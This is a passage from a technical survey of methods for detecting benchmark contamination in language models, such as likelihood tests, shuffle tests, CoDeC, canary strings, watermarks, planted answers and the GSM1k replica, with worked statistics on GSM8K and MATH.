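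| Detector (AUROC, %) | Wikipedia, split by date | Wikipedia, same source | Mathematics exercises, same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 65.1 | 52.8 | 48.5 |
| Min-K% | 69.5 | 53.6 | 49.6 |
| Min-K%++ | 70.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Reference method | 63.3 | 61.8 | 51.1 |

Most of the detectors' apparent success on Wikipedia disappears once the two groups come from the same source. The collections differ in other ways too, so dates may not explain the whole drop. The reference method holds up best, but Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models and kept the one that worked best, which inflates its score. On mathematics, every detector performs close to chance. Of MIMIR's seven sources, only code from GitHub was clearly detectable, at 73 percent with loss alone.

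These results make sense. A large model usually trains on each text only once or a few times, among a huge number of others, so a single text leaves a weak trace.

GSM8K problems may be easier to detect than the mathematics exercises in MIMIR, which are machine-generated and closely resemble one another, because each GSM8K problem has its own story. An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to this. They inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of web text, trained LLaMA 7B on the result, and tested how well detection methods could tell these items from 200 others from each benchmark. Perplexity reached an average AUROC of 84 percent and Min-K% 86 percent. Benchmark items became easier to detect as the researchers added more web text around them, perhaps because the items stood out more. News articles that resembled the rest of the training text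 became harder to detect.

However, the items were in the last text the model trained on, and the result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the original rate, Min-K% fell from 91 to 64 percent on the BoolQ benchmark and from 74 to 56 percent on TruthfulQA. None of the benchmarks tested mathematics.

The difficulty remains in work from 2026. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% and Min-K%++ have average scores of 56 to 62 percent across five models, depending on the length of the text. Min-K%++ scores higher at only one of the four lengths. *Gap-K%* (2026), which bases its detector on the gap between a token and the model's top prediction, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two test collections.

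The same problem arises when a researcher compares an old benchmark with a new one. GSM8K and AIME 2025 differ in release date, difficulty, vocabulary and length, and any of these could cause a difference in loss. Likelihood can still provide some information about whole models. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that models which gave GSM8K items a higher likelihood tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems.

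### Comparing a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the mismatch by comparing a benchmark only with reordered copies of itself. Benchmark files usually list their items in a fixed but arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not give this order a higher probability than any other. If a model does, it most likely trained on the file.

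The statistical assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the items was equally likely when the benchmark's makers put the file together. The researcher joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-likelihood, and repeats this for m random shuffles. If b shuffles have a higher likelihood than the published order, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher likelihood than each of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles have a higher likelihood than the published order, p is 0.05. This p-value is the chance that a clean model would produce a result at least this extreme, not the chance that the model is clean.

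With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01, and a p-value of one in a billion would need about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks of neighbouring items, using 50 blocks in most of their experiments. In each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with few shuffles. It also detects a model that gives the published order only a moderately higher likelihood, if it does so in most blocks.

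They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text and copies of ten test sets, then ran the test on it. For the seven test sets with at least ten copies, the block test gave p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower. For the three with a single copy, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. In a further experiment, the test became reliable at around four copies.

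On GSM8K, the test gave p-values of 0.594 for LLaMA 2 7B, 0.507 for Mistral 7B and 0.619 for Pythia 1.4B, so it found no evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value in the survey of public models was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a science benchmark. The paper treats this result as borderline because the survey involved many tests.

The negative results on GSM8K rule out very little, because the test detects only copies that keep the items verbatim and in the published order. It misses single problems posted on a forum, reworded versions and synthetic imitations. It can also give a false positive if a benchmark has a natural order, for instance if its items are numbered. Oren and colleagues suspected this for at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. To check for false positives, they ran the same tests on a model trained only on biomedical papers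 and found no significant results on the benchmarks they tested.

### Adding examples from the same dataset

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, also works on whole datasets but doesn't depend on their order. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the average log-likelihood of an item by itself and then again with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The difference is

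Δ(x) = L(x with another item before it) − L(x alone),

where both terms cover only the tokens of x. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative.

An unfamiliar dataset should usually produce a positive Δ, because the added item gives the model information about style and format. In one example, adding a GSM8K problem about ticket prices made Pythia 1.4B assign higher probabilities to most of the tokens in another GSM8K problem, about boys and girls in a class. A model that has trained on the dataset already has this information, and the added item may lower its confidence, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to disrupted memorisation.

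On 13 models whose training data are public, CoDeC separated whole datasets that were in the training data from datasets that were not with an AUROC of 99.9 percent, compared with 75.7 for loss and 78.5 for Min-K%. The objection about mismatched groups applies here too, because the training sets were broad sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub and the unseen sets were mostly benchmarks, recent books and news. In another experiment, fine-tuning models on ten datasets, including GSM8K, raised every CoDeC score above 90 percent. This partly answers the objection, because the texts were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the kind of text can't explain the rise.

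But CoDeC also gives high scores to material that is similar to the training data. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, the score was high on MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. They say a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, but they treat scores above 80 percent as strong evidence of contamination and scores from 60 to 80 percent as ambiguous. Most unseen datasets score below 20 percent, but some reach 60.

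Qwen2.5 is a useful check on CoDeC because its developers deliberately trained it on the GSM8K training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. CoDeC gave one version with 1.5 billion parameters a score of 100 percent on the training set and 27 percent on the test set, so it can sometimes distinguish known items from similar ones. But it gave the version with 72 billion parameters only 45 percent on the training set, and so missed exposure that the developers had disclosed. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation.

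### The 2026 audit of GSM8K and MATH

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models that write out calculations as graphs for a program to execute. They ran CoDeC on the benchmarks they used for this, comparing four recent models with Pythia 1.4B, whose training data predate the release of both MATH and GSM8K.

| Model (CoDeC score, %) | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
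|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 3B Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Senatorov and colleagues read the high scores as strong evidence that MATH and GSM8K were partly in the training data of all four recent models. By Zawalski and colleagues' thresholds, however, Falcon's scores are ambiguous and the other six scores show no evidence of contamination. The case for contamination therefore depends on the comparison with Pythia. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing models, but prefer a reference model of similar size and design.

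The gap to Pythia is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Recent models have probably trained on far more mathematics, including synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so an added example would improve their predictions less than Pythia's even if they had never trained on GSM8K itself. Pythia may also be an imperfect reference for MATH, since many of those problems were online before the benchmark existed.

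Senatorov and colleagues built GSM8K+ to determine whether models' scores on GSM8K came from memorisation. They kept each problem and the structure of its solution but gave the four arithmetic operators new meanings, which differ from problem to problem. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so that 5 + 3 is 6. They changed the solutions to match and added the new definitions to every prompt. They argue that GSM8K+ shares everything with GSM8K except the specific text a model could have memorised, and they conclude from the score of 0.0 percent on GSM8K+ that the original scores came from memorisation.

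The added definitions are a simpler explanation. Every GSM8K+ item contains a similar passage about operators, so one item in the prompt makes the passage in the next much easier to predict. Zawalski and colleagues found that highly repetitive datasets score 0 whether or not the model trained on them, and that added labels lower the score even for training data. The size of the effect fits this explanation. The average Δ was between +1.1 and +1.4, so the typical probability of a token roughly tripled or quadrupled (if the logarithms are natural).

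The memorisation account also does not easily explain why the score fell to zero. GSM8K+ still contains the original questions word for word, so if the model had memorised them and the added item disrupted that memory, some of the disruption should remain. More likely, the gain on the repeated passages outweighed any change in the rest of the text. A control version of GSM8K with equally long definitions that give the operators their ordinary meanings would test this. If its score also fell to zero, the 0.0 percent would not be evidence for or against memorisation.

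Senatorov and colleagues also cite Qwen3 4B's answers after they trained it on GSM8K+. The graphs it wrote led to the correct answer under the new operator definitions for 44.3 percent of the problems. The answer it then stated was correct under those definitions for only 0.2 percent, but matched the original GSM8K answer for 42.0 percent. They conclude that the model was still giving memorised answers. But a model that ignores the definitions and does ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answers. Changing the quantities as well as the operators would distinguish the two explanations.

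### Models trained on long worked solutions

Likelihood tests depend on a difference between training items and similar unseen ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that this difference can almost vanish in reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. They randomly split the questions in each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, in half. They trained models on one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested whether detectors could tell the halves apart. Because the split was random, the detectors couldn't rely on differences in date or topic.

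The result depended on the starting model. When Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, learned long reasoning from a mixture of clean data and these benchmark solutions, loss and Min-K% separated the seen half of the benchmark items from the unseen half with an AUROC of about 73 percent. A stronger method that used a reference model reached 89 percent. When models already advanced at reasoning were trained on the benchmark solutions, almost all of the ten or so detectors performed close to chance on every benchmark, even though the models' scores rose sharply. The training had made the models more confident on the unseen half as well.

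A simple model shows why this removes the signal. Suppose training raises the average log-likelihood of solutions to all problems of a certain kind by g, and raises it by a further m for the problems that were in the training data. A detector that compares the two groups can use only m, because g is the same for both. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

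AUROC = Φ(m / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take invented values of g = 0.5 and s = 0.15. If m is 0.3, the AUROC is 92 percent. If m is 0.02, it falls to 54 percent, although training has still raised the likelihood of every solution by at least 0.5.

A model that has learned a general way of writing solutions has a large g and a small m. Its outputs on a new problem resemble its outputs on a training problem because it applies much the same patterns to both. Spiesberger and colleagues saw accuracy gains carry over in a similar way when training on half of a puzzle benchmark raised scores equally on both halves.

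Developers of reasoning models seldom publish the worked solutions they train on, so an outside researcher can usually test only the question and the final answer. Training may have raised the probability of the worked solution more than that of either one.

A result near chance therefore doesn't rule out contamination in a reasoning model. It also doesn't show that the model recalls its answers, since the model may have learned a method instead.

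### What a positive result means for a circuit

A researcher who suspects that a circuit mixes recalled and computed answers would like to first separate the items the model has seen from those it hasn't. The ordering test and CoDeC can't do this because they give one result for a whole dataset. Loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++ score each item, but a weak detector separates the items poorly. Min-K%++ has an AUROC of 58 percent on Wikipedia text from a single source. If a detector with that AUROC follows the same simple model, half of the items were in the training data, and the researcher splits the items at the median score, then about 56 percent of the more suspicious half and 44 percent of the other half were in the training data. Circuits found on the two halves would average over almost the same mixture of seen and unseen items.

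Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had seen an item. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on a few copies of the MATH test set showed a clear trace of it, but their scores on it barely improved. Many items with a clear trace would therefore be ones the model answered by computation or got wrong.

A model may also have seen a question without having seen its solution. When Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC separately to the questions and solutions in MATH-500, several models scored high on the questions, but every model scored fairly low on the solutions. A likelihood test run only on the question therefore doesn't directly measure whether the answer was in the training data.

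If the researcher tests only the answer, computation can look like memorisation. A model that can multiply 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 without writing anything down should give 624 a high probability immediately after the James question, even if it has never seen the item.

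## Canary strings, watermarks and planted answers

Likelihood tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows what probability a clean model would assign to the same text. Dataset publishers can avoid this problem by adding random content before release. A model that never trained on the dataset could match that content only by chance.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a unique string placed in a dataset. If a model later outputs the string or assigns it an unusually high probability, this reveals that the model was trained on that dataset. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used canaries to measure whether models memorise private details, such as a credit card number in an email.

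In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the nine digits chosen at random, to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They then ranked all billion possible versions of the sentence by the probability the model gave them. The inserted version came first and was about 15 times more probable than the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

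They summarise such a result as the canary's exposure, in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted one).

With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), an inserted one that ranks first has an exposure of 20 − 0 = 20 bits. At rank 1,024 its exposure is 20 − 10 = 10 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. The maximum for nine random digits is about 30 bits. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in fine-tuning data, still uses this formula and notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates.

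A clean model's ranking is unrelated to which candidate the researchers drew. The chance that its exposure is at least *e* bits is therefore 2⁻ᵉ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

Exposure can be high even when the model never outputs the canary. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences had an exposure of only about 10 bits, which means it ranked in roughly the top thousandth of candidates. But a translation model had fully memorised its canary after four insertions among 100,000 sentence pairs.

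### Identifier strings in benchmark files

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks described in a 2022 paper, made canaries common in benchmarks. Its files contain a fixed hexadecimal string, and developers are supposed to filter any document that includes it from training data. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one so that a single filter would catch them all.

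Researchers can also use the canary string after training to check whether a model has memorised it. Each random hexadecimal digit carries 4 bits, so a model that never saw the string would guess even ten digits correctly only about once in a trillion attempts. The test is meaningful only if the model can't search the web.

Several models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. The forum post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reproduces it reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and OpenAI therefore left the benchmark out of its results.

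For the other models, the string is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because a model can learn it from blog posts and discussions of benchmarks without training on any task files. According to the forum post, Google doesn't filter by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. A model trained on the remaining text could reproduce the string despite having trained on few of the questions.

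A canary string reveals little about whether a model memorised a particular item, even when the task files were in its training data. The string is the same in every file, so it appears in the training data far more often than any one problem. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog entry, quotes a test in which the base version of GPT-4 recited large portions of the code for only 4 of 19 benchmark tasks, including "Simple arithmetic".

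A model that fails to reproduce a benchmark's canary string may still have trained on the benchmark, because people can copy its problems into a forum without the string. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which releases a benchmark with a canary, acknowledges that the canary detects only verbatim echoing. *AgentFairBench* (2026) searches for exact matches and then for near matches, in case a model changes a character or cuts the string short. It attaches the same string to the public repository and the private test items. If a model reproduced the string although its developers had never had access to the repository, that would suggest a private leak. Different strings for the repository and the test items would have made that inference much simpler.

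Neither GSM8K nor MATH seems to have had a canary string at release. Both predate the BIG-bench paper, and neither Cobbe and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues mention one when they describe how they built their datasets. A string would not have kept GSM8K out of GPT-4's training data anyway, because OpenAI deliberately included part of the GSM8K training set.

### Watermarked benchmarks

A watermark spreads the marker through the wording of the questions, so nobody can remove it by deleting a line. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each question before release. At every step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The rewording model adds a constant δ to the scores of all green tokens before it picks the next token.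 With δ = 4, this multiplies the odds of a green token relative to a non-green one by e⁴, or about 55. One reworded science question reads "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73 percent of its tokens are green.

To test a suspect model, the benchmark's makers feed it the reworded questions and record its most likely next token at each position. If S of the N predictions are green, then

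p = Σ C(N, j) / 2ᴺ, summed over j from S to N.

This is the chance of getting at least S heads in N tosses of a fair coin. Each combination of context and prediction counts only once, so a repeated phrase isn't treated as independent evidence.

Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and replaced some of the 10,000 training batches with batches containing three watermarked benchmarks. These were the science benchmark ARC-Easy, its harder companion ARC-Challenge and a sample of 5,000 MMLU questions. The table gives the p-value and, in brackets, the accuracy gain in percentage points.

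| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test thus becomes reliable at about the point where contamination starts to raise scores noticeably. But it works by adding up a very slight bias over many predictions, so it would detect almost nothing from a single question of 20 or 30 tokens. After 16 contaminated batches, only 53 percent of the predictions on ARC-Easy were green, and the p-value was tiny because there were 47,000 predictions.

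This method is hard to apply to mathematics because there are few ways to reword a precise problem without changing it. Sander and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter rewording model spoiled some questions. A 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these failures, but it needed a much larger δ to produce as many green tokens. The test also loses power if the suspect model splits text into tokens differently than the rewording model does.

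Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, did get a watermark to work on GSM8K. They made several rewordings of each item, each with its own key, then published one at random and kept the others private. For each item i they computed

dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions,

and used a t-test to check whether the average d was below zero. A clean model should have no preference, because all the versions come from the same process. This avoids a flaw in tests that compare an original text with a rewording. On four of the five benchmarks where Rastogi and colleagues tried it, a simple classifier could tell human originals from machine rewordings by their words alone.

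They then continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens in which each published test item appeared once. For GSM8K, the p-value was 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻³ when the rewordings had no watermark. It was 0.38 for a Pythia model that had not trained on the items, and 0.47 when they tested the contaminated model on other GSM8K items with the same watermark, so the watermark key alone did not explain the low p-value.

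Ordinary membership inference performed at chance on the same items. Both results can hold because, with 1,000 items, a p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ requires an average difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the published version has the lower perplexity for about 55 percent of items. The evidence is therefore conclusive for the file as a whole but only slightly better than chance for a single item such as the James problem.

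The private versions could still be useful to interpretability researchers. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a contamination test on the residual stream that needs an exchangeable twin of the benchmark, and notes that most benchmarks don't have one. A set of private rewordings would provide one.

### Planted answers

Canary strings and watermarks show that a model trained on a particular text. To find out whether the model is recalling answers, a benchmark's makers can publish answers that nobody would reach by solving the problem.

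In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted answers using trigger phrases. They replaced a tenth of a benchmark's items with marked ones that end in a phrase such as "Trust your intuition". For each phrase, they drew one answer option at random and made it the official answer to every item with that phrase. On a marked part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options, Llama 2 7B Chat chose the planted option on 9.2 percent of the marked items before training on the data and on 97.5 percent after a single pass through it.

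One phrase is not enough for a reliable test, because an unsure model may favour one option and match the planted one by luck. With one phrase, two of the five clean models that Cheng and colleagues tested did so. They therefore used up to eight phrases and counted a phrase as active if the model's most frequent choice on its items was the planted option. If there are B phrases and K options, the number of active phrases in a clean model follows a binomial distribution with B trials and probability 1/K, so

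P(at least τ active) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from τ to B.

With eight phrases and ten options, the chance that a clean model has at least seven active phrases is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. All five contaminated models had seven or eight active phrases on MMLU-Pro, and no clean model had more than one. The method also works without answer options. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the planted answers were opening sentences such as "I love questions like this!". Llama 2 was the hardest contaminated model to detect on this dataset, with four of six phrases active, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.127 percent.

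The formula limits false positives but doesn't guarantee detection. In the main experiments, the models trained directly on the marked test set, which is much heavier exposure than a few copies in a web crawl would give.

Because many items share the same phrase and planted option, a model can learn the rule "this phrase means option A" without remembering any particular problem. Adding the phrase to a new question would show whether the model had learned this rule. A planted answer shows recall of a specific item only if it is unique to that item.

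### Randomised answers

A wrong official answer makes an item useless for scoring. To avoid this, Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 giving each item several valid answers and publishing only one, chosen at random. A model that hasn't memorised the published answers then can't score above a known ceiling.

Suppose the James problem ends with the instruction "Then add either 0 or 1, as you like." Both 624 and 625 are now valid, and a coin toss decides which one becomes the official answer. A model that solves such problems perfectly but hasn't seen the official answers should score 50 percent on average, even if it prefers adding 0 or 1, because the coin toss is independent of that preference. On 200 such items, it would reach 65 percent less than once in 50,000 attempts.

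If a model recalls the official answer to a share r of the items and solves the others with accuracy a, its expected score is

r + (1 − r) · a/2.

If a model solves every problem it doesn't recall, a score of 70 percent implies that r, the share it recalls, is 40 percent. A weaker model must recall more to get the same score.

But a low score doesn't rule out recall. A model with r = 0.3 and a = 0.2 scores only 37 percent, well below the ceiling. An evaluator who has kept both valid answers can still detect the recall by looking only at the items where the model gave one of them. The model does so on 44 percent of items, and 84 percent of those answers (37 / 44) match the official one, compared with half for a clean model.

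The answers in GSM8K and MATH can't be randomised without changing the questions, because each problem has a single answer.

### Labelled examples of recall

Planted answers are valuable to interpretability researchers because they can identify individual outputs as recalled. If the published answer to the James problem were 641, a model that gave 641 would almost certainly have recalled it, because 641 is prime, so no product of the quantities in the problem equals it. A researcher could then look for the circuit behind such answers and compare it with the circuit for problems the model has never seen.

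With only two valid answers, a match on one item could easily be luck. If the problem instead asked the model to add any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the probability of a chance match would be 0.1 percent. Even then, the model could have computed 624 and recalled only the number to add.

With ordinary contamination, as on a real GSM8K item, recall and computation lead to the same number, but a wrong planted answer makes them conflict. The researcher then sees recall only on items where the model gives the planted answer, and those may be the most strongly memorised ones. The conflict may also activate parts of the model that play no role when recall and computation agree. A circuit for planted answers may include many of the parts used for computation, as *Reason to Rote* often found with memorised wrong labels.

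### Copies already in circulation

All these methods require a benchmark's makers to act before releasing it. Cheng and colleagues say their method can't protect existing benchmarks. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits models without markers, treats planted markers as stronger evidence, but only if the makers placed them before exposure.

Someone could publish a marked edition of GSM8K today, but unmarked copies and synthetic data derived from them would remain in circulation. A model that memorised the answer 624 from an old copy would show no trace of the new marker, so a negative result would not rule out training on the old edition. A positive result would still show that the model had trained on the new one.

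The mistakes in the original GSM8K are the closest thing it has to a marker. After Cobbe and colleagues repaired or removed the problems on which their workers disagreed, they rechecked a sample and still found disagreement on 1.7 percent. At that rate, about 17 of the 1,000 test problems have a wrong answer or an ambiguous question. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the dataset may have recalled it, but it may also have misread the problem the same way its writer did.

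## Fresh replicas and altered versions of known problems

Researchers can still write problems that no model has seen, although they can no longer plant markers in the copies of GSM8K and MATH already in circulation. A fresh replica is a new problem set that matches an old one in style and difficulty but is absent from the training data. An altered item is a known benchmark problem with its numbers, wording or structure changed. If a model scores lower on the new problems than on equally hard familiar ones, it may have recalled some of the familiar answers.

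### Building and checking GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a fresh replica of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps and wrote a new one that also takes that many, without help from a language model. In one new problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the model must find the selling price that would give him a $24 profit.

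A second group solved every problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers threw out the problems on which the group's answer differed from the intended one, about a third of the 2,108 drafts, and a final audit left 1,375. The answers to these were still slightly larger than those in GSM8K. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 to match GSM8K's answer sizes, leaving 1,205.

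People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Nineteen annotators were shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem at a time, and earned a reward for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83 percent of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. If annotators guess whenever they don't recognise the new problem, they recognised it only about 2.3 percent of the time, since 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.2 = 0.218.

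The check on difficulty was weaker. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But individual results varied by about one problem either way, and with so few people, the true difference could be anything from half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one problem more. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models predating GSM8K scored similarly on both sets, but this is little evidence of equal difficulty, because the GPT-2 model in their results solved less than 1 percent of either.

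### What the models scored

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues put five solved GSM8K problems before each question. They then repeated the test with eight examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format. The table shows some of the 63 models they tested.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
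| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the frontier models of 2024 showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frontier developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or that their models may reason well enough to solve new problems even after training on GSM8K. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

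Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, shows how to test whether a gap could be chance. The standard test for two proportions is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of problems, and p the score on both sets combined. The full GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so p is 0.536 and the denominator is 0.0199. The gap of 0.062 then gives a z of 3.1, or 3.17 with unrounded scores. If phi-2 were equally good at both sets, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 0.15 percent of the time.

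That would be strong evidence if phi-2 had been chosen in advance, but Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models. A strict correction for that many tests requires a probability below 0.08 percent, and phi-2's is slightly above it. The evidence is stronger for the Phi family as a whole, since all six models scored higher on GSM8K than on the replica. With the other prompt, however, phi-2's gap shrinks to 3.4 points and z to 1.74, so the gap depends on the prompt as well as the model.

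### Whether the gap follows likelihood

If recall causes the gaps, models that assign GSM8K a higher likelihood should have larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues found this relationship but report its strength inconsistently. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36, while the analysis gives that figure as the rank correlation itself, which would make r² 0.13. The lower value fits better with the other rank correlation they report, a Kendall's tau of 0.29, which usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.4. Their Pearson r², which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, lies between the two at 0.26.

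Math-Shepherd is an exception, with one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood for GSM8K. Its developers trained it with synthetic data on the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked the reasoning for GSM8K problems but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models are also exceptions, with a high likelihood but almost no gap. Their developers published the training data and found very few GSM8K problems in it.

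A developer can also produce a gap without a leak, by choosing whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* adds that the replica may be harder in a way nobody controlled for, or that a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style. Scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these causes produced a gap.

### The release of GSM1k and newer scores

Zhang and colleagues kept most of GSM1k private to protect it from contamination. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95 percent accuracy on it. The set is now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face. The files there date from about March 2025, although the set may have become public later.

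Other groups have begun to use GSM1k. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to test the SDAR-Chat models, general chat models that fill in blocks of text over several passes, because they sometimes beat models specialised in reasoning on GSM8K. The SDAR-Chat models score up to 88.4 percent on GSM8K, and their scores drop by 2 to 7 percent on GSM1k.

The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Math* page stopped in January 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6 percent on GSM1k, followed by GPT-4o with 95.7 and Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because people picked out each model's final answer. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2 percent on the leaderboard but 82.4 in the paper, where a program marked some correct answers as wrong because of their format. The leaderboard has no GSM8K scores, so it doesn't show how each model's results differ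 between the two benchmarks.

Now that GSM1k is public, it can enter training data. Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked while they were testing commercial models, but they planned to publish those with the rest.

### What a gap measures

Suppose a model can solve a share q of problems unaided and recalls the answers to a share r of the old benchmark. If recall is always right and unrelated to difficulty, its score on the old benchmark is

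r + (1 − r)q.

On an equally hard replica it scores q, so the gap is r(1 − q), and

r = gap / (1 − q).

For phi-2, r is 0.062 / 0.496, or 12.5 percent. That is about 165 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and 22 percent of those phi-2 got right. The estimate is rough because the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 2.3 to 10.1 points, which puts r between about 5 and 20 percent. With the other prompt, r is 7 percent. If GSM1k is 2 points easier than GSM8K, r rises to 16 percent.

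Under the same assumptions, phi-2 could have solved about half of the recalled problems without recalling the answers. Those problems don't contribute to the gap, because recall doesn't raise the model's score on them. The gap is the share of problems that the model recalls and could not otherwise solve, even if recall is related to difficulty.

This makes the gap a poor guide for strong models, as the formula shows.

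| Share of answers recalled | Gap if the model can solve 50% | If it can solve 90% | If it can solve 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 3 points | 0.9 points |
| 60% | 30 points | 6 points | 1.8 points |

GPT-4o's gap was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points given the number of problems. If GPT-4o had recalled 30 percent of GSM8K, the expected gap would be 2.1 points, so the result can barely exclude that much recall. The recalled share could be far higher if it consists mainly of problems GPT-4o could also solve.

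Equal scores on a benchmark and its replica show that the model can compute such answers, but it may still retrieve the answers to the familiar benchmark problems from memory. A circuit found on that benchmark may therefore be retrieving answers rather than computing them.

### Changing the numbers

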